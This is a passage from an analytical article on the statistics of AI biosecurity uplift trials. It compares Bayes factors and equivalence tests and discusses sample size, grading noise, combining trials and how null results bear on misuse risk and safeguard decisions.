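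Much of this disagreement comes from comparing a test of a point null with a test of an interval, and some may come from the wide prior that Pawel and colleagues used. An interval Bayes factor with the same margin tests the same hypothesis as the equivalence test, so any remaining disagreement comes from the prior and from how much evidence each method requires.

### The case for each method

A 2021 simulation study by Linde and colleagues recommended the interval Bayes factor over equivalence tests and credible intervals, on the grounds that the other two had limited ability to recognise equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the methods had been used with their usual cut-offs, which allow different rates of false claims of equivalence.

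They repeated the simulation with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios. This time they adjusted the Bayesian cut-offs so that all the methods would wrongly declare equivalence equally often when the true effect was exactly at the margin. The interval Bayes factor, the credible interval and an improved version of the equivalence test then performed almost identically. The standard pair of one-sided tests still did worse when samples or margins were small. The prior scale made no visible difference once the cut-off was adjusted for it.

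In the simulations, limiting false claims of equivalence to 5% required a Bayes factor cut-off between 4 and 196, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior. A cut-off of 3 is therefore more permissive than an equivalence test at the 0.05 level, which is consistent with the two methods giving different results on whether the Active Site workflow result rules out a doubling. The simulated groups had at least 50 people each, so the exact cut-offs do not apply to a trial with four teams per arm.

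Campbell and Gustafson conclude that the choice between equivalence tests and Bayes factors should rest on principle, not on which method seems to perform better. Equivalence tests limit how often, over many trials, researchers will wrongly declare a model safe when the true effect is beyond the margin, which is attractive to a regulator who has to apply one rule to many developers. Decisions based on Bayes factors minimise the average loss from errors if the prior is right. With even prior odds and equally serious errors, choosing whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favours gives the lowest probability of a wrong choice.

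If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one, the same reasoning requires a BF01 above 10 to clear a model when the prior odds are even. At a threshold of 1 point, LLM A's BF01 of 3.0 favours "no meaningful uplift" but would be too low to clear the model.

Pawel and colleagues also consider "which is better?" the wrong question. They say that equivalence tests have known error rates, while Bayes factors treat the two hypotheses symmetrically and show how far a reader should change their mind. Intervals are useful to readers who reject the analyst's threshold, because they can compare the interval with their own. But checking whether a threshold falls inside an interval doesn't show whether it is near the centre, where values fit the data well, or near the edge, where they barely fit.

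## How sample size and noise limit the evidence for no uplift

If the two arms tie exactly, the Bayes factor depends only on the prior scale and the standard error, so researchers can calculate before recruiting anyone how much evidence for no uplift a trial of a given size could provide.

### The Bayes factor from an exact tie

When the observed difference is zero, the formula for scores reduces to BF01 = √(1 + τ²/s²), where τ is the prior scale and s the standard error. In standardised units, where 1 is the standard deviation of individual scores, a trial with n people per arm has s² = 2/n. A tie therefore gives

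BF01 = √(1 + nτ²/2)

The second column of the table applies this to a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. The third column instead uses a single alternative, an effect of exactly 0.5, for which a tie gives BF01 = exp(0.125/s²) = exp(n/16). The last column uses the half-normal prior again and shows how strongly the data would favour uplift (1/BF01) if the observed difference were 0.5 instead of zero.

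| People per arm | BF01 from a tie, prior scale 0.5 | BF01 from a tie, single effect of 0.5 | Evidence for uplift if the difference is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 75 | 3.2 | 110 | 43 |
| 200 | 5.1 | 270,000 | 65,000 |

The Los Alamos pilot had 5 people per arm, OpenAI's study had 25 per arm in each of its two groups, and Active Site's had about 75. With the half-normal prior, a tie between arms needs 64 people per arm to reach a BF01 of 3 and 792 to reach 10.

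These sample sizes are optimistic because they assume an exact tie, which is rare even when the model is useless. The LLM arm will finish ahead by chance in half of such trials, which lowers BF01, and behind in the other half, which raises it. A tie is the middle result, so a trial with 64 people per arm has only a 50% chance of reaching a BF01 of 3. An 80% chance requires about 360 per arm.

When success is rare, the strength of evidence from a pass/fail outcome depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, approximate the squared standard error of a log odds ratio as 4 divided by the total number of events, which here are successes. With a prior scale of 1, Active Site's nine workflow completions would have given a BF01 of only 1.8 if the two arms had tied. A tie would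 need 32 completions to reach a BF01 of 3, or about 540 participants at the observed success rate.

### Why evidence for the null grows slowly

An uplift hypothesis with a half-normal prior includes effects so small that they would produce almost the same data as no effect. As a trial grows, it rules out large effects first, but it can't rule out effects much smaller than its standard error. With 25 people per arm, the standard error is 0.28 and 43% of the prior lies below it. With 200 per arm, those figures fall to 0.1 and 16%. The share of the prior below the standard error shrinks roughly in proportion to the standard error, so in large trials BF01 grows only with the square root of the sample size, and doubling BF01 takes four times as many people.

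Evidence against a false null grows much faster than evidence for a true one. If the true effect is 0.5, the estimate moves more standard errors away from zero as the trial grows, so the null's likelihood falls exponentially.

In an example from Pawel and Held, a trial needs far more people to support the null than to detect a real effect. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the target is a Bayes factor of 6. If the true effect is 0.5, a trial with 153 people per group has a 95% chance of reaching the target. If the true effect is zero, the same trial has about a 20% chance of reaching 6 in favour of the null, and raising that chance to 95% would take 6,691 people per group. A non-local prior, which excludes effects near zero, reduces the group size needed to support the null to 997 but increases the size needed to detect the effect to 302.

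Testing for "no meaningful uplift" also avoids most of the slow growth in evidence, because the alternative no longer includes tiny effects. If the threshold is 0.5 standard deviations and the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, equal mean scores with 25 people per arm give an interval Bayes factor of 8.7 against meaningful uplift, compared with 2.0 for the point null. With 75 per arm, the interval Bayes factor is about 300. A small trial can provide useful evidence against a large effect if the scores are reasonably precise.

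### Differences between people and teams

Halving the spread of the scores is worth as much as recruiting four times as many people.

Part of the spread in results comes from differences in participants' ability. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The odds ratio between the LLM arm and the internet arm was 1.8, so a one-standard-deviation difference in reasoning scores was associated with about as large a difference in success as LLM access was. Prior biology experience had almost no association with success among these novices (odds ratio 1.02).

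Researchers can remove some of this noise by measuring ability beforehand and adjusting for it. If a test has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score, adjusting for it removes a quarter of the variance, so 25 people per arm provide as much information as 33 would without it. Active Site gave its reasoning test at the end of the study, when some participants had already left. Zhang and colleagues tested ten of their participants both with and without the model. This removes more of the noise, but it works only if people can't carry over what they learned from the model.

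RAND's teams varied even more, and Mouton and colleagues thought a team's make-up mattered more than access to an LLM. Some teams doubted they could achieve their scenario's goal and pursued a lesser one. Members also differed in how much they knew about dual-use research and how much time they could commit.

According to Mouton and colleagues, their sample could have detected a difference of about 1 point, and a sample ten times as large would be needed to detect the 0.22-point difference they observed. Even that seems too small. With ten times as many teams, the standard error for the two models combined would fall from 0.46 to about 0.15, so a difference of 0.22 would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero. For that difference to be significant in a two-sided test, the trial would need about 17 times as many teams. A tenfold increase would also add only modest support for the null. With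 a prior scale of 1 point, the BF01 from an observed difference of zero would rise from 2.4 to 6.9.

An easier improvement is to compare teams that worked on the same scenario. The adjudicators considered the second scenario the easiest biologically, and its teams had the highest or joint highest biology score in every condition. Subtracting each internet team's score from that of the LLM A team with the same scenario removes these differences in difficulty and lowers the standard error for LLM A from 0.69 to 0.55 points. But BF01 at a scale of 1 point rises only from 1.6 to 1.8, and four differences are too few to estimate their spread well.

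Mouton and colleagues also suggest giving all teams the same background information and more specific guidance. This would reduce noise, but they argue elsewhere that red teams should be diverse because attackers are. If the teams are too similar, the result may be precise but apply to only one kind of attacker.

### Disagreement between raters

Grading error also adds noise. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in the quality of the work rather than from grading error. If reliability is 0.6, the uplift in points stays the same, but the variance of the scores is 1/0.6 = 1.67 times what it would be with perfect grading. A trial with 25 people per arm then has the same standard error as a perfectly graded trial with 0.6 × 25 = 15 people per arm.

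With a prior scale of 0.5, measured in standard deviations of perfectly graded scores, a grading reliability of 0.6 lowers the BF01 for a tie from 2.0 to 1.7. Reaching a BF01 of 3 then takes 107 people per arm instead of 64. The 0.6 is only an illustration, but the same calculation works for any reliability.

Using several raters helps, up to a point. If m raters score each plan and any two scores for the same plan have a correlation of ρ, those m scores are worth

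m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. For eight raters and a correlation of 0.6, that is 8/5.2 = 1.5. Four plans with eight ratings each therefore provide about as much information as six plans with one rating each, and nowhere near as much as 32 separate plans. Averaging eight ratings raises the reliability from 0.6 to 0.92, which removes most of the grading error, but it does nothing about the differences between teams.

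An analyst who treated the eight ratings of each plan as separate observations could get a misleading Bayes factor from RAND's data. If the ratings had the same spread as the plan scores, the standard error for LLM A would fall from 0.69 to 0.24, and BF01 would rise from 1.6 to 2.8 with no additional plans.

RAND's ratings were also not fully independent. Before final scoring, the expert who gave a plan its lowest score explained that score to the others, and then the expert who gave the highest did the same. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it can also spread one person's mistake, so close agreement afterwards doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. Mouton and colleagues report that the experts mostly agreed before discussion, and suggest discussing only major disagreements in future. The time saved could be used to grade more plans, which would reduce noise more than extra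 discussion of the same 12.

Laboratory trials can avoid much of this problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement, such as a sample's optical density rather than a note that someone produced "a high yield".

### What partial progress and timing add

Pass/fail scoring gives the same score to someone who never started a task and someone who failed at the last step. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted an ordinal regression model for each of the four tasks they had divided into steps. The model estimates how much access to an LLM multiplies the odds of reaching a more advanced step.

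In this kind of model, the information about the odds ratio is roughly proportional to 1 minus the sum of the cubed shares of participants at each level. Only 8.5% of participants completed the RNA measurement task, so its pass/fail result gives 1 − 0.085³ − 0.915³ = 0.23. If the same participants had been spread evenly across the task's six levels, the figure would have been 0.97. Recording the step each participant reached could therefore provide up to about four times as much information as recording only pass or fail.

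The probability that the LLM arm was more likely to advance ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks. However, the lowest steps were very easy to reach. Participants reached the first by reporting that they had started, and in three of the tasks they reached the second by requesting any materials, even the wrong ones. In molecular cloning, people with LLMs made their first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate to people without them. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Starting sooner may matter little for misuse if people then fail at the same hard step.

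The model also assumes that the odds ratio between the arms is the same at every step, which is doubtful for cloning, where the LLM arm led at every step except the last. Across all the tasks, the LLM arm led at 21 of the 22 steps, but these are not 21 independent results, because everyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

Intermediate outcomes can mislead in other ways. The researchers registered a milestone for each task, which for virus production was the share of cells that took up the new genetic material. Ten people in each arm reached it, but 14 in the LLM arm and 9 in the internet arm met the criterion for final success, which was based on the amount of virus, so the milestone was not simply an easier version of the final outcome.

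The timing of successes adds information that pass counts leave out. For cell culture, comparing pass counts gave a one-sided p-value of 0.059, while a log-rank test, which compares how quickly people in each arm succeed, gave 0.012. Pawel and Held approximate the squared standard error of a log hazard ratio, which compares the two arms' rates of success over time, as 4 divided by the number of events. With 95 successes, the standard error is about 0.21, and a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 gives a BF01 of about 0.22. The pass counts gave a BF01 of 0.44 with a prior of the same scale on the log odds ratio, so including the timing roughly doubles the evidence for uplift.

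Different measures of time can give different results. For pipetting, the log-rank test gave p = 0.016, but a comparison of average time to success gave p = 0.36. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which measure to use.

### Repeated tasks and the pooled model

Giving each participant several tasks reduces the influence of luck on any one task. The formula for raters also applies to tasks. Active Site's planners assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and at virus production. If OpenAI's five tasks had the same correlation, five scores from one person would be worth 1.9 independent scores, and 25 people per arm would provide about as much information as 48 who did one task each. The gain is limited because an unusually able person tends to do well on every task.

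Hong and colleagues fitted a more flexible pooled model, which estimates the LLM's effect on each task as a compromise between that task's own results and the average across tasks. Estimates for tasks with few successes move furthest towards the average. For the core workflow, the raw risk ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32, with a 77.8% probability that the true ratio was above 1. Most of that change comes from the results of other tasks, including cell culture.

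For a typical task, the model puts the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%, which makes a positive effect about six times as likely as a negative one. This ratio doesn't compare a positive effect with no effect. A rough way to make that comparison is to treat the model's estimate of 1.42 and its interval as an ordinary result. With half-normal priors on the log risk ratio, BF01 is then about 0.75 at a scale of 0.5 and 1.1 at a scale of 1. The pooled data therefore suggest that any effect was probably positive, but they barely distinguish a positive effect from none.

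Hong and colleagues selected this post-hoc model from four by comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, using a score where higher is better. The two models that allowed for differences in participants' skill scored −309.0 with pooling and −310.8 without it, while the two that did not scored −362.7 and −364.9. This is strong evidence that skill varied, but the difference between the top two scores is negligible. There is therefore little reason in the data to prefer pooling, although they report that the pooled estimates were broadly similar across models.

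The tasks also depended on each other, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and they chose how to divide their time. An LLM that helped only with cell culture could therefore raise the number of people who produced virus. Generalising to a "typical" task is also hard to justify, because the model was fitted to only five tasks, one of which was basic pipetting. The 6 to 1 odds are a good reason to run another trial with this analysis registered in advance, but they should not replace the main outcome.

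### Planning for a target Bayes factor

Planning for high power doesn't ensure that a null result will be informative. Pawel and Held describe a trial of the antidepressant mirtazapine for agitation in dementia. The investigators aimed for 111 patients per group to have 80% power to detect a 6-point improvement. The observed improvement was 1.74 points (p = 0.53), and BF01 against the planned effect was only 2.7.

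Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Bayes factor design analysis*, instead plan for a target strength of evidence. Stefan, Gronau and colleagues (2019), in *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior*, describe the steps for a trial with a fixed sample size:

1. Choose a true effect, or draw one from a distribution, and simulate a trial of the planned size.
2. Calculate the Bayes factor from the simulated data.
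3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
4. Do the same with a true effect of zero.
5. Count how often the Bayes factor reaches the target for the correct hypothesis and how often it reaches it for the wrong one.

The fourth step matters most for a trial that may find no uplift. If few of the simulated trials with a true effect of zero reach the target, the planners know in advance that a null result will probably be inconclusive.

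Pawel and Held provide formulas that make simulation unnecessary in common cases, and a free R package called bfpwr. For a test of zero against a single effect of 0.5, their formula gives 80 people per arm for an 80% chance of a Bayes factor of 10. Because both hypotheses are single values, the same sample size gives an 80% chance of reaching 10 for the null if the null is true. A Bayes factor of 3 takes 52 people per arm, compared with about 360 for the half-normal prior. These smaller samples are enough only if 0.5 is the effect people are worried about. The formulas also assume that estimates follow a bell curve, which is unsafe for very small trials.

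Larger trials are expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an account published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At the same average cost per participant, a trial with 792 people per arm would cost about $20 million, though the true figure would be lower because most of the costs were fixed. According to the account, finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money.

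### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Researchers can let the results determine the sample size. In a sequential design, they calculate the Bayes factor as results arrive and stop when it reaches a boundary, such as 6 to 1 for or against uplift. Stefan and colleagues explain that, unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor needs no correction for these repeated looks. Early stopping can still produce misleading results, but if the null is true and the statistical model is right, the probability of ever reaching 10 to 1 in favour of uplift is at most 10%.

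A trial of a model that gives no uplift could run for a very long time because evidence for the null grows slowly, so researchers usually set a maximum sample size. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, a registered brain-imaging study, started with 20 people per group and stopped at a Bayes factor of 6 or at 60 people per group. Its simulations gave a 61% chance of detecting a medium effect before the maximum. Under the half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, no observed difference between groups of 60 would give a BF01 of only 2.9, so an uplift trial with the same limits would seldom reach a BF01 of 6.

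Paired comparisons make such a design more practical. *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* reports simulations of a sequential design with paired tests and at most 95 participants. When the true effect was zero, 58.3% of the simulated studies reached a Bayes factor of 10 for the null, and another 27.7% ended with a Bayes factor of at least 3.

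A sequential design would have been useful in the Active Site trial because the researchers could have kept recruiting when far fewer people succeeded than the planners had expected. But all 153 participants started together and worked for eight weeks, so there was no natural point at which to add more. METR raises the possibility of a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting as companies release new models. Four leading models appeared during the Active Site trial, so a running Bayes factor in a continuous trial would probably combine the effects of different models, unless the researchers analysed each model separately, with smaller samples.

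### The argument for description over power

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. They argue that people vary, that success is hard to measure, and that regulators and developers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer from these studies. The researchers prefer detailed records of each stage, including the number and type of mistakes, and observations of how people use the AI.

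The researchers' own observations show that such records can lead to ideas that a pass rate would not. In preliminary sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix that problem, but some users found that its long answers slowed the work down. Based on these sessions, the researchers suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

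The argument is persuasive for a study with five people per arm, where even a tie would give a BF01 of about 1.3, but it is less persuasive as a general rule. Observers can see that a model helped someone with a step, but they need a comparison group to know whether that person would have managed without it. In the pilot, three of the five people in the internet arm completed the procedure within two attempts. Some developers also use trials to make something close to a go/no-go decision, as Anthropic did when it compared its results with numerical thresholds. Detailed records can support the statistical analysis, because counts of mistakes at each stage are a richer outcome that makes a Bayes factor more informative.

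Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for sample size in place of a power calculation. The number of people in the LLM arm should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a recent failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which they say is enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such case, and a 95% chance requires about 300. They also don't explain why the chance of giving up should equal the share of people whom the AI helps.

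## From the Bayes factor to a judgement about misuse risk

The Active Site workflow result favours no effect over a doubling of the completion rate by a factor of 2.6. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial should now put the probability of a doubling at 28%. Someone who began at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, should now put it at 61%, because dividing those odds by 2.6 leaves 1.54 to 1.

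The table adds two more starting points and a much larger effect, a fivefold increase. The same result gives a Bayes factor of 39 against an effect of that size. Each column assumes that there is either the stated effect or no effect.

| Probability of uplift before the trial | After, if uplift means a doubling | After, if uplift means a fivefold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 28% | 2.5% |
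| 80% | 61% | 9% |
| 95% | 88% | 33% |

The readers who began at 50% and 80% can accept the same trial results and still disagree about whether uplift is more likely than not. Their odds of uplift shrink by the same factor, so the second reader's remain four times the first reader's. For the probability of uplift to fall below 10%, the first reader needs a BF01 above 9 and the second needs one above 36. Strong enough evidence would bring both probabilities close to zero, but a trial with nine successes can't provide it.

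A high starting point was defensible in mid-2025. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 had by then outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A reader who doubted that exam results carry over to laboratory work would have started lower.

Readers disagree much less about very large effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which fits the last column well.

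### When a trial could not have shown uplift

These figures hold only if the trial had a fair chance of revealing any uplift. It may not have had one if the model refused to answer, the participants used it badly, the sessions were too short, or the people who would benefit most did not take part.

Let q be the probability that, if uplift exists, the trial could not have shown it at any sample size. In that case the data are exactly as probable as they would be under the null. Otherwise they are as probable as the ordinary calculation says. Averaging the two possibilities gives the probability of the data under uplift, and dividing the null's probability by that average gives

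usable factor = 1 / (q + (1 − q) / BF01)

With a BF01 of 10 and a q of 0.3, the usable factor is 1 / (0.3 + 0.07) = 2.7.

| q | BF01 of 2.6 | BF01 of 10 | BF01 of 100 | Upper limit (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Recruiting more people can raise BF01 but does not change q, so the usable factor cannot exceed 1/q at any sample size. If q is 0.3, a trial with a BF01 of 100 is barely more useful than one with a BF01 of 10. Training participants or removing refusals would be a better use of the money.

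The correction also changes how a believer in uplift should judge the trial. With a BF01 of 10 and a q of 0.3, someone who still thinks uplift exists after the null result should raise their probability that the trial could not have shown it from 30% to 81%. Critics can therefore reasonably blame the design, but only if they would have named the flaw, and given it a probability close to q, before seeing the data.

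q should not include small samples or rare successes, because they have already lowered BF01. It should also exclude problems that shrink the measured effect without hiding it completely. For example, if poor prompting meant that only half of the participants could benefit, a true doubling would look like an increase of 50%. The trial could still detect that in principle, so the analyst should test the smaller effect instead. For the Active Site workflow, testing a risk ratio of 1.5 lowers the Bayes factor from 2.6 to 1.5.

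### The evidence for each cause

Nobody has measured q for any of these trials, so it has to be a judgement. The trials do contain evidence about each cause.

Refusals mattered most in RAND's exercise, where LLM A declined many detailed questions. They can't explain the Active Site result, because its models ran without safety classifiers. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Refusals are a flaw if the trial is meant to measure what a model could do without safeguards, but they are part of the true effect of a model that the public can only use with safeguards.

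Prompting is a greater concern. Everyone in the Active Site trial received four hours of general training in using LLMs, but Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image. A photograph of a cell culture might have helped the model diagnose a problem. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often beat novices who were using them, so those novices were not getting the best available help.

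However, people who used the models more in the Active Site trial were not clearly better at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39 for heavier use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, and 0.95 for uploading more images. This weakens the prompting explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the first interval is wide and the amount of use was not randomized, so people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

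A real attacker could take months, while sessions in OpenAI's trial lasted at most five hours. Active Site gave participants up to 156 hours, but it released the tasks at different points over the eight weeks, and nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer.

The Active Site trial's choice of participants limits what it can show about people other than novices. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. METR stresses that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice attempting work they could not otherwise do. OpenAI's experts gained more from GPT-4 than its students did, which is weak evidence that a trial of novices could miss uplift for trained people. A q of well over 0.5 would be defensible for the Active Site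 result if the question is about experts, but q should be much lower if the question is about untrained students using the models of the time.

A trial can also exaggerate the help an attacker would get. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and simplified some of the cloning work. METR thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

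### Combining several trials

Multiplying the Bayes factors from separate trials is correct if the uplift hypothesis specifies a single effect size and the trials share no participants, but it is usually wrong if the hypothesis has a prior over effect sizes.

If ten trials with 25 people per arm each end in an exact tie, each trial alone gives a BF01 of 2.0 under a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 standard deviations. Multiplying the ten unrounded factors gives about 1,200. But the ten trials together are equivalent to one trial with 250 people per arm, and a tie in that trial gives a BF01 of only 5.7. Multiplying the factors is a mistake because it uses the original prior ten times. After the first tie, large effects are less plausible, so the uplift hypothesis predicts smaller effects, which the second trial can't easily distinguish from zero. The second tie therefore multiplies the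 BF01 by 1.3, and each later tie multiplies it by less.

The correct procedure is to update the prior over effect sizes after each trial and use the result as the prior for the next. The order of the trials does not affect the final result. Multiplying Bayes factors that were each calculated from the original prior can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two trials each produce an estimate one standard error above zero, and the prior scale is three standard errors. Each trial gives a BF01 of 1.2, and their product, 1.5, favours the null. Analysed together, the trials give a BF01 of 0.92, which slightly favours uplift, because two modest positive results are stronger evidence of uplift than one.

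For the two laboratory trials, a half-normal prior of scale 1 on the log odds ratio gives a BF01 of 2.2 for the Active Site workflow and 0.60 for the first attempt at Los Alamos. Their product is 1.3. If the analyst first updates the prior on the Active Site result, the Los Alamos factor becomes 0.72 and the product is 1.6, but the combined evidence is negligible either way.

That calculation also assumes that both trials measured the same effect, which is doubtful, because they differed in the models, the task and the help that participants got from experts. A better analysis lets the true effect vary between trials. The analyst widens the updated prior before applying it to the next trial, and widens it more when the models, tasks or participants differ more. If the effects were unrelated, one trial's result would not change the prior for the next. Multiplying the trials' separate Bayes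 factors would then be correct, but the product would compare "no uplift in any trial" with "unrelated effects in all of them", which is rarely the comparison anyone wants.

The correction also depends on whether trials share a flaw. Suppose two independent trials each have a BF01 of 10 against the same single effect size and a q of 0.3. If their flaws are unrelated, each trial has a usable factor of 2.7, and together they give 7.3. If the same flaw affects both, such as novices who don't know what to ask, the analyst should combine the trials first and correct once. The result is 3.3, only slightly more than the 2.7 from one trial.

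### How quickly an old null loses relevance

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and the strongest models it tested are now several generations old. An old null result is evidence about a newer model only to the extent that the newer model's uplift, if any, would already have been present in the old one. Let r be the probability that the old model gave no uplift, given that the newer one does. In that case the old data are as probable as under the null, so r takes the place of q in the same formula. With a BF01 of 2.6 and an r of 0.7, the usable factor for the newer model is 1.2. A reader who began with an 80% probability that the newer model gives uplift would move only to 77%.

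Evidence of uplift stays relevant for longer than a null result does. If a later model is at least as capable as an earlier one that helped people, it should help them too, unless its safeguards are better.

The best evidence about r comes from records of what went wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, of the Active Site chat logs and laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis focused on choosing the right DNA fragments from a library and a suitable method for joining them, a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as having asked for the right ones, but many had asked for several fragments, only some of which were correct. In their final attempts, 27 people used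 the wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

Among people with a workable plan, 41% completed the hands-on step. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12, and the LLM arm's success rate would have been about 32%, compared with 18% in the internet arm. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even with one.

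Bad advice from a model is a strong reason to set r high, but it does not belong in q, since a model that gives it really does provide less uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. Before this reanalysis, forecasters who knew the trial's result predicted that 7% of the LLM arm would complete the workflow in a 2026 repeat. That now looks low, although nobody has published such a repeat.

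The positive trials are less direct evidence that the null result is out of date than they seem. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer-based tasks, but they used models from the same period as Active Site's, so the difference in results has more to do with the task than with the age of the models. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview did use a newer model and found uplift, but only in written protocols, whereas the mid-2025 models had fallen short in laboratory work.

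Experts disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work protects against misuse. One explanation of the Active Site result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this term covers very different skills. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, and learn to run a whole protocol in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

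The Active Site data support part of this argument. More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either arm succeeded at cloning or virus production within eight weeks, so "learnable in weeks" does not apply to the whole workflow.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. RAND published this paper a year after its own trial found no significant effect. The two findings are compatible because the paper relies on examples of what models can explain, while the trial measured how much better teams did with them. Without a comparison group, examples can show that help is available but not how much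 difference it makes.

A full trial for every new model would be impractical. METR proposes running one about every six months and relying on cheaper benchmark tests in between. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes how to connect the benchmarks to the trials. Researchers would identify where a model failed to help trial participants, write test questions about those failures, and check whether newer models still fail. The fragment-selection reanalysis is an early example. If newer models still failed in the same places, r would be low and the old null result would remain useful.

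### How forecasters changed their risk estimates

The survey by Parry and colleagues shows how forecasters responded to a null result. Before the trial's results were known, 77 forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

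Of the 15 people who had forecast the trial's results most accurately, six lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it. The median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, so the change may not be due entirely to the trial's results.

A small change is reasonable even for someone whose belief about uplift changed a lot, because uplift from AI is only one contributor to the risk:

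total risk = risk without uplift + probability of uplift × extra risk from uplift

When forecasters in the survey imagined a future trial in which 25% of the LLM arm succeeded and 5% of the internet arm did, their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore only about doubled the estimated risk. If those two figures are used as rough values for the risk without and with uplift, a reader who gives uplift a 50% probability would put the total risk at 0.5%. A trial that lowers that probability to 28% reduces the total risk to 0.41%, so the probability of uplift falls by 44% but the total risk by only 18%. Ruling out uplift completely would still leave a risk of 0.3%.

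Much of the remaining risk doesn't involve novices using chatbots. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and an attack could also come from trained people who need no help. A novice with uplift would still have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, and the trial tested neither step. The forecasters treated the trial as more informative about skills than about outbreaks, lowering their estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

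### Safeguards when errors have unequal costs

If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is k times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one, safeguards have the lower expected loss whenever the probability of uplift is above 1/(1 + k). When k is 10, this threshold is about 9%.

The readers who ended at 28% and 61% should therefore both favour safeguards, even though the first now thinks uplift is unlikely. A BF01 that favours the null does not justify removing safeguards if the probability of uplift is still above the threshold. SecureBio considers an erroneous all-clear much worse than a false alarm, which would make k large, but it does not give a number.

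Correcting for an insensitive trial can change whether safeguards are the better choice. A reader who starts with a 20% probability of uplift ends at 8.8% with a factor of 2.6, just below the 9% threshold. With a q of 0.3, the usable factor is 1.8 and the reader ends at 12%, so safeguards are again the better choice. A reader who starts at 50% would still choose safeguards after any null result from such a trial, because the factor is at most 3.3, which leaves the probability of uplift at 23% or higher.

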